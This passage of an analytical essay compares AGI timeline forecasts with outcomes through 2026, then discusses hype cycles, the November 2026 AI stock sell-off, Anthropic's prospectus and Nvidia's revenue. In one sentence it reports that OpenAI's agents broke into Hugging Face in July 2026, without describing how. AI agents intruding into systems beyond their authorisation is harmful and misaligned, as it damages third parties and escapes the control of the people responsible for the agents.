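|---|---|---|---|
| First panel, Ana | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| First panel, Ben | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| First panel, Carla | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Second panel, Ana | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Second panel, Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Second panel, Carla | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Both panels have medians of 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, yet the median chance of AGI by 2050 is 47.5% in the first panel and 20% in the second. Multiplying the medians is exact only if ranking the experts by how sure they are of AGI gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. That is probably close to true of real experts, so 40% is a reasonable rough figure.

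The same rough method gives about a 20% chance that AGI arrives within 13 years, by 2039. The summary "Experts expect AGI in 2050" therefore sounds more reassuring than the experts' actual answers.

### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can check the date for AGI yet, but the same panel has answered questions with nearer deadlines. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. It had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, including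 MMLU.

A reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. On a test this small, one lucky solution raises a score by almost seven percentage points. Still, the panel had expected about two solved problems in 2026 and five by 2030, so luck would have to explain a large gap between the forecast and the result.

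The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon fared similarly. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that any model could complete 80% of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. More than four-fifths of the growth expected in eight months had appeared in under three weeks. The experts' forecast will be too low if any model improves on Mythos by more than about a tenth before the end of December. Naam's extrapolated figure of four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that one already has.

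The panel underestimated progress in mathematics by years. Todd (2026) compares its forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The Navier–Stokes proof seems to have met that condition 14 years before the deadline, if mathematicians accept it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving a problem of that kind was even later, about 2054.

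Benjamin Todd sits on the LEAP panel and argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is not a neutral judge. But he also faults his own forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

The panel's errors were smaller outside benchmarks, and its bears were most accurate about AI's effect on the economy. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

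### Grading the optimists

*AI 2027* overestimated the overall pace of AI progress. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the scenario's writers put progress at roughly two-thirds of the pace they had described, and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. However, the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also described the course of events its writers considered most likely, in which AGI arrived earlier than in their median forecast.

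Their lowest mark, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In the comments on a Second Thoughts essay, Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, said the team had since decided that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they first thought, so the mark didn't mean that progress had been only 17% as fast as expected.

A hypothetical example shows how that produces such a low score. Suppose they first estimated that AI was making research 10% faster and would make it 22% faster a year later, but now think the true figures were 2% and 12%. Measured from their original starting estimate, the gain is 2 percentage points out of an expected 12, or 17%. Measured from the corrected one, it is 10 points, or 83%. The rate of improvement was close to what they expected, but they also made a mistake in estimating the starting point.

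Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this forecast checkable by specifying that such a system should be able to do virtually all AI research without people, as well as most remote scientific work and white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed.

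Redwood's analyst gave the forecast about a 6% chance and worked backwards to see what it would require. Engineers at AI companies would have to work almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. By December, AI would have to do essentially all of their work. Engineers are estimated to have worked about 1.6 times as fast in the first half of 2026, which is far below that path. Anthropic still has some months left, but the forecast looks likely to miss.

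The analyst's doubts rested partly on METR's trend, which pointed to an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Mythos passed that mark in May. A sceptic can be right to reject an extreme forecast and still be too slow about the trend used to reject it. (The same analyst thinks AI at least as capable as Anthropic describes is more likely than not within ten years.)

Amodei had also said that AI would be writing 90% of code by sometime between June and September 2025, but Redwood judged that this hadn't happened. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Observer, though this was a remark rather than a measured count. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months.

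### Too high on tests, too low on revenue

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, has made errors in both directions. Her January 2026 predictions about software soon seemed too conservative. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she had given a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year. The newsletter's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that she raised this to more than 100 hours after Claude Opus 4.6 appeared. The new figure may be impossible to check, because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

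A year earlier she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark she forecast. But she had underestimated the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which she expected to reach about $17 billion by December 2025. It reached about $30 billion.

Those predictions were part of a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how the survey's 421 forecasters did. Cotra came third.

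| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of the three companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

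The survey had given forecasters an outdated revenue figure to start from, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of their error. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion.

Customers spent almost twice as much as these unusually bullish forecasters expected, which counts against the view that AI does well on tests but is of little use to anyone. Cotra's December 2026 forecast of $110 billion for the three companies also looks low, since two of them had reached $100 billion by July. But revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a firm can pay for AI before it gains much from it.

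Counting hits and misses would be a poor way to compare the two camps. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 33 hits among 69 graded forecasts since 2018, or 48%. It gives no probabilities for them, so the hit rate doesn't show how bold the forecasts were.

### From next year's scores to 2050

Half of the AI Digest forecasters expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected it later scored slightly better on the 2025 questions, but the difference could be chance. The 2025 scores therefore don't show whose long-range date was right.

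People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Erdil expects the automation of all remote work to take decades, but his forecast doesn't depend on benchmark progress stalling, because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing a whole job. Rapid progress on FrontierMath should hardly change his mind, but it should change the mind of a panelist who put AGI in 2050 because she expected FrontierMath to remain unsolved until 2030.

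It is hard to say how far such a panelist should move a 2050 forecast for AGI. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to take about five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, but it took little more than one. If AGI also takes a quarter of the expected time, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 become six, and AGI arrives in 2032. But if the experts' mathematics forecast was four years too late and they are right about how long the remaining steps will take, AGI arrives in 2046.

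The panel's repeated misses in coding, mathematics and software tasks support the larger correction, though they aren't independent, since the same models improved on all of them. Its better record on jobs and GDP supports the smaller correction. So does the timing, because the experts gave their dates for AGI in spring 2026, when they had already seen some of the unexpected progress. The panel's record is good evidence that 2050 is too late as a middle estimate, but not that 2032 is right.

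No one has a track record at forecasting AI 24 years ahead. The institute's longest check of forecasting accuracy so far comes from a tournament it held in 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that came due by mid-2025, on which experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall. That result gives no reason to favor either 2047 or 2050.

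Trends can also change. Cotra suggests that a year-long project may be little more than a set of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, AI that reliably does two-week tasks might soon manage projects of any length, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. She doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that need no wider understanding might itself take two months. Even after quadrupling her forecast for software, she kept her estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 at 10%.

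### What counts as AGI

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from people using one word for different things.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI Digest survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2030 |
| Scott Alexander | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
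| LEAP experts | AI that beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

Alexander gives his dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, the difference between his "90%" and the panel's "every" could account for many years of the gap between their forecasts. If AI met the panel's standard in nine out of ten occupations by 2034 and in the rest by 2050, Alexander and the panel could both be right.

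Alexander forecasts adoption separately, giving even odds that AI will do half of knowledge work less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of it. Someone who won't call a system AGI until it has changed most offices might therefore agree with him about the technology but give a date in the 2040s. The panel's definition requires only that the system be for sale at an acceptable price, not that it be adopted.

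80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises Metaculus's definition of AGI as too strict in requiring robotics, which lags behind, and too loose in not requiring AI to carry out long projects. A system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) avoids the term "AGI" and forecasts an "Automated Coder", which exists when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That could happen long before AI outperforms the best accountants and lawyers.

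But definitions can't explain the whole gap. The AI Digest survey used the most demanding definition in the table, since it seems to have included physical work, yet its forecasters still gave a middle date twenty years before the panel's. Most of them found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction. The choice of forecasters seems to matter at least as much as the definition of AGI. The institute could measure the two effects separately by asking its own experts to date several of these milestones in the same survey.

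## Swings in opinion and investment from 2025 to 2026

Predicted dates for AGI depend on who gives them, how they define AGI, and when they are asked. From the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, opinion about AI swung from excitement to disappointment, back to excitement, and then to alarm. Investors kept buying until the autumn of 2026, then sold heavily. People often explain such swings with the hype cycle.

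### Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

Gartner, a technology advisory firm, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. In Gartner's account, a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking, and expectations climb to a peak where hype exceeds proof. Expectations then fall into a "trough of disillusionment", recover slowly, and level off at a "plateau of productivity", when the technology comes into wide use.

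The curve combines two older ideas, which Steinert and Leifer (2010) examine in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*. One is that excitement about a new technology rises and then fades. The other is that the technology matures along an S-shaped path, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Adding the two gives a peak, a dip and a recovery.

Researchers disagree about how often technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle curve. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that the scientific literature contained little experimental support for the curve, despite its popularity with corporate clients. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's records and found "incongruences". But *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study by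 Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 emerging technologies went through all five stages.

The Economist gave a much lower figure in 2024, estimating that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through a trough of despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Since the fifth that recover are four in ten of those that fell, only about half of all breakthrough technologies fell into a trough.

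Even a curve with the right shape may reflect people's behavior more than the technology. In the simulations in *Modeling Hype*, feedback between expectations, media attention and technical progress was enough to produce the overshoot.

### Why a place on the curve settles nothing

Suppose public attention to a technology is the sum of a burst of hype and a slower rise in real use. With invented numbers, let the hype in year t be 10e^(−(t−3)²/2) and real use be 6/(1 + e^(−(t−8))). A second technology gets the same burst of hype, but nobody finds a use for it.

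| Year | Attention to the useful technology | Attention to the useless one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.0 |

In year 5 both are in the trough, and an observer could hardly tell them apart. Calling it a trough assumes a recovery will follow, which is the point in dispute.

The problem is worse when someone assigns the position afterwards, because every outcome then fits some stage. Rising interest fits the first climb or the recovery, and falling interest fits the trough. For example, web traffic to generative AI tools dipped in mid-2023, which could have been mistaken for the start of disillusionment, but researchers quoted in Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* suspect it dipped because students were on holiday.

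Gartner publishes some placements in advance. According to Prospect's *escaping the tech hype cycle*, Gartner's 2024 chart showed generative AI entering the trough and predicted that it would reach the plateau in two to five years. That gives a date, between 2026 and 2029, but not the share of firms that would have to be using the technology. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts AI agents at the peak and reports that only 17% of organisations had deployed any. This could support either the bear case that agents are about to disappoint or the bull case that most of the growth is still to come.

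### From reasoning models to GPT-5

The excitement of early 2025 followed OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. A podcast episode recorded in January 2026 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours describes what company leaders were saying back then. Sam Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei thought two to three. *AI 2027* then reached a huge audience.

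GPT-4.5 had already disappointed some people, including Ruthenis, in the spring. Doubt spread much further in the second half of the year, especially after GPT-5 came out in August. The podcast's host gives several reasons for this. Training on mathematics and code had not made models good at booking flights or organising events. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from letting them think for longer, and the world didn't have enough chips to multiply thinking time again. Models also seemed far more impressive in demonstrations than useful at work.

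The host wasn't sure about this reasoning, because AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before and had found something else to scale each time. The point about thinking time also depended on prices staying the same. In an update the following month, he cited Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, an answer that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in two to three years. OpenAI had paid about $4,500 a question for its first high score on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles, and matched that score a year later for $11 a question.

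According to the podcast, a cruder story circulated among journalists and academics, in which progress had more or less stopped, AI was useless, and the companies selling it might soon go bankrupt. That same winter, Marcus predicted that the bubble had peaked.

### Early 2026 and the alarm of September

Opinion reversed within weeks. Over the winter holidays, many programmers and some non-programmers discovered what Claude Code could do. In early February, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and both companies claimed that their new models had helped to build themselves. When 80,000 Hours published the January episode as an article, its host added an update saying that short timelines were popular again. He suspected that opinion had swung too far in 2025 and was now swinging too far the other way. He also suggested that the models might have become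 good enough to be worth using at work, which would cause a burst of adoption even if they were improving no faster than before.

In September 2026 the main feeling among people close to the technology was alarm. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the Navier–Stokes announcement came on 8 September. Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow development of advanced models.

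At the start of 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in July 2031. By January 2026, the median had moved 28 months later, to November 2033. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032, 13 months earlier than in January.

Measured progress didn't reverse in this way. The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose from about 142 in December 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, and GPT-5, the supposed failure, was in the middle of the trend. A forecaster in 2025 could still have had good reason to change a predicted date. For instance, the discovery that reasoning didn't carry over to messier work was relevant to what future models would do, but an index of current ability wouldn't reflect it. Still, the swings were much larger than the scores could explain.

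They were also badly timed. The podcast's host cites October 2025 as a time of relative calm, but METR dates the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to that month.

Sceptics have steadily shortened their timelines despite the swings in opinion and investment. The host cites an article by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who noticed that people such as Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used to say that AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it came at all. By 2025 they were saying it was about ten years away.

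### The sell-off of November 2026

In November, METR's findings about Anthropic persuaded some AI researchers that AI was about to advance dangerously fast, while investors worried that it wouldn't earn enough.

Share prices had been falling since early October. In the week ending 20 November, the Nasdaq, an American index dominated by technology companies, fell 10%, its worst week since March 2020, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). More than half of the fall came on Friday, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* puts the seven largest technology companies' combined loss in value at over $4 trillion in a month and a half.

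Few of the causes that NHPR lists concern how well AI works. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive. Democrats, who had promised tougher regulation of AI and slower construction of data centres, had won both chambers of Congress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after a scandal.

Some of the doubts did concern the product. In October Gartner (2026) described investment in AI as strong but the value firms got from it as uneven. On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% that day (Inquisitr, *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide*, 2026), and the fall in AI shares helped wipe out the market's gain for the week (Newsday, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase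 Wall Street's gain*, 2026). OpenAI could still have been growing, though, and outsiders don't know how ambitious its targets were.

### Losses, spending and borrowed money

The financial bear case is that AI companies have promised to spend far more than their customers will pay them, and will be in trouble when investors stop covering the difference. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* repeats an estimate that technology companies could invest up to $7 trillion in infrastructure by 2030, while forecasts of revenue from it go no higher than $3.6 trillion. That revenue would cover about half of the investment, before any running costs. The comparison is a little unfair because a data centre finished in 2029 will keep earning revenue after 2030, although its chips will need replacing long before the building does.

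Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, let outsiders check some of this. It showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

Most of that loss involved no spending. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributes the loss largely to a rise in the value of bonds that their holders could convert into Anthropic shares. If a company borrows $10 billion through such bonds and its shares then triple in value, the bonds may be worth about $30 billion. The company has to report the extra $20 billion as a loss even though no money has left its account. An earlier draft of the prospectus, which Dina (2026) describes from a Reuters report in *'We must pay Google the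 difference'*, gave a loss of $42 billion for 2025, or about $8 billion without a $34 billion accounting charge.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. The $80.7 billion figure does not show that Anthropic sells its product at a ruinous loss.

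Anthropic's computing commitments are a better argument for the bears. The draft listed $518 billion of computing power that the company had agreed to buy and largely couldn't cancel, and a month later Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The share sale in November brought in another $91 billion, which together with the $131 billion covers a little over a quarter of that total. The rest has to come from customers or more borrowing.

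Bulls reply that AI companies are gaining customers fast enough. Anthropic's revenue in the three months to June was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, and more than half of the Fortune 500 had each spent at least $100,000 with it over twelve months. According to 80,000 Hours, AI companies also make money on each additional paying user, before counting the fixed costs of research, training and marketing.

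Whether that is enough depends on how fast the fixed costs grow. If a developer keeps $120 a year from each subscriber and spends $6 billion a year on research and training, it breaks even with 50 million subscribers. If it doubles that spending every year to keep up with rivals, it needs 100 million the next year and 200 million the year after. The fifteenfold growth Anthropic reported would easily exceed this, but no company can grow that fast for long. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its growth could decline, and Mowshowitz notes that it slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

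Another worry is that some of the money goes in a circle. Nvidia owns shares in AI developers, including Anthropic, and lends to them, while they buy its chips. If Nvidia lends a developer $10 billion and the developer spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $10 billion at once, but it gets the money back only if the developer's customers pay. The European Central Bank has warned that such links make it harder to see who would bear the losses from AI debt.

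A financial crash could therefore slow AI progress. If falling share prices make borrowing harder, companies will postpone data centres, and developers will reach the limits on computing power sooner. A bear who predicted a plateau because they wrongly believed LLMs couldn't improve any further might then appear to have been right.

### A wager on Nvidia's sales

People who bet on a crash have to agree on what counts as one. In a wager on the Effective Altruism Forum, the criteria included Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion.

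The revenue has instead risen, from $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 to the $107.6 billion Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October. The latest figure is more than double that of a year earlier. Revenue would have to fall by 92% to meet the criterion, which would take a year if it halved every quarter.

Nvidia's shares had fallen 48% from their 2026 peak by late November, but a bear who predicted that fall would still be far from meeting this criterion, which depends on Nvidia's sales. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance that AI shares will halve, but thinks Nvidia's sales would fall by at least 92% in only one in ten such crashes. They should put the chance of meeting the criterion through a crash at 6%.

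Nvidia's figures warrant caution for two reasons. In early December the company delayed its quarterly filing, and it had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, according to a Financial Times headline carried in finanzen.at's *Stock Market Midday, Dec. 4* (2026). Some of its customers also depend on its loans. But the revenue figure would have to be more than twelve times too high to change the result. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue came from the largest cloud companies. Those sales alone are seven times the threshold.

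Nvidia would be badly exposed if demand fell. In six months, its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion, or about ten months of revenue at the October rate. Sales also lag demand, since today's chips fill orders that customers placed before the sell-off.

### What the dot-com crash shows

In the late 1990s, investors put large sums into internet companies that often had no profits and sometimes no revenue, and many of those companies failed in the crash that began in 2000. The internet went on to become as important as its promoters had said, but investors had misjudged which companies would profit from it, how much and how soon.

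This can happen because a share price depends on expected profits. An industry might earn $5 billion a year while its shares are priced on the assumption that it will earn $100 billion a year in a decade. If investors then decide that $40 billion is more likely, the shares might lose 60% of their value, even though investors still expect the industry's earnings to grow eightfold.

Higher interest rates can bring prices down even if nobody changes their mind about profits. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year will pay about $32 today for $100 of profit 15 years from now. One who wants 10% will pay about $24, a quarter less. AI companies are especially sensitive to this because so much of their expected profit is many years away.

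The sell-offs of 2026 and 2000 look similar in size so far. By late November 2026 the S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, had fallen 11.6% from its October peak, compared with nearly 15% between its peak in 2000 and the end of that year, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarised by Fakti.bg. Shares in Oracle, which had borrowed heavily for data centres, had fallen 60%, compared with 37% in the earlier crash. The Journal's James Mackintosh thinks that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but that nobody can yet tell whether a larger bubble around AI as a whole is deflating too.

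An investment strategist who spoke to NHPR doubted that companies such as Meta and Apple would go out of business as the dot-coms did, but he was less sure that investors would get the returns they hoped for. With AI, as with the internet, large companies could survive for many years while investors' returns fall short. The crash of November 2026 is therefore evidence about prices and perhaps about profits, but it is very little evidence of when AGI will arrive or how widely people will use AI.

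### Who gains from hype and from doubt

AI companies have a reason to encourage high expectations, because they need investors' money. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus presents self-improving AI as the core of its business plan. Critics often dismiss even warnings about dangerous AI as advertising, on the theory that a product that might end the world must be powerful. The prospectus fits that theory poorly. It lists risks, as such documents do, but Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. A company that thought fear attracted investors would probably have emphasized the danger there.

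Sceptics have interests as well. Marcus has a newsletter whose readers expect him to find fault with AI, and after more than twenty years of criticising neural networks he would have something to lose by admitting he was wrong. A columnist who has called AI a bubble since 2023 has a reason to treat each fall in share prices as the bubble bursting. Gartner sells advice on when to adopt new technologies, and companies would need less of it if technologies didn't go through confusing cycles. Forecasters who expect AGI soon have audiences too, as the success of *AI 2027* showed.

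None of these motives makes a claim false, but they are a reason to give more weight to statements when the speaker has something to lose by being wrong. Anthropic can be sued over false figures in a prospectus, which is not a risk for a chief executive guessing about AGI on a podcast. Marcus also took a risk by betting money on his forecasts.
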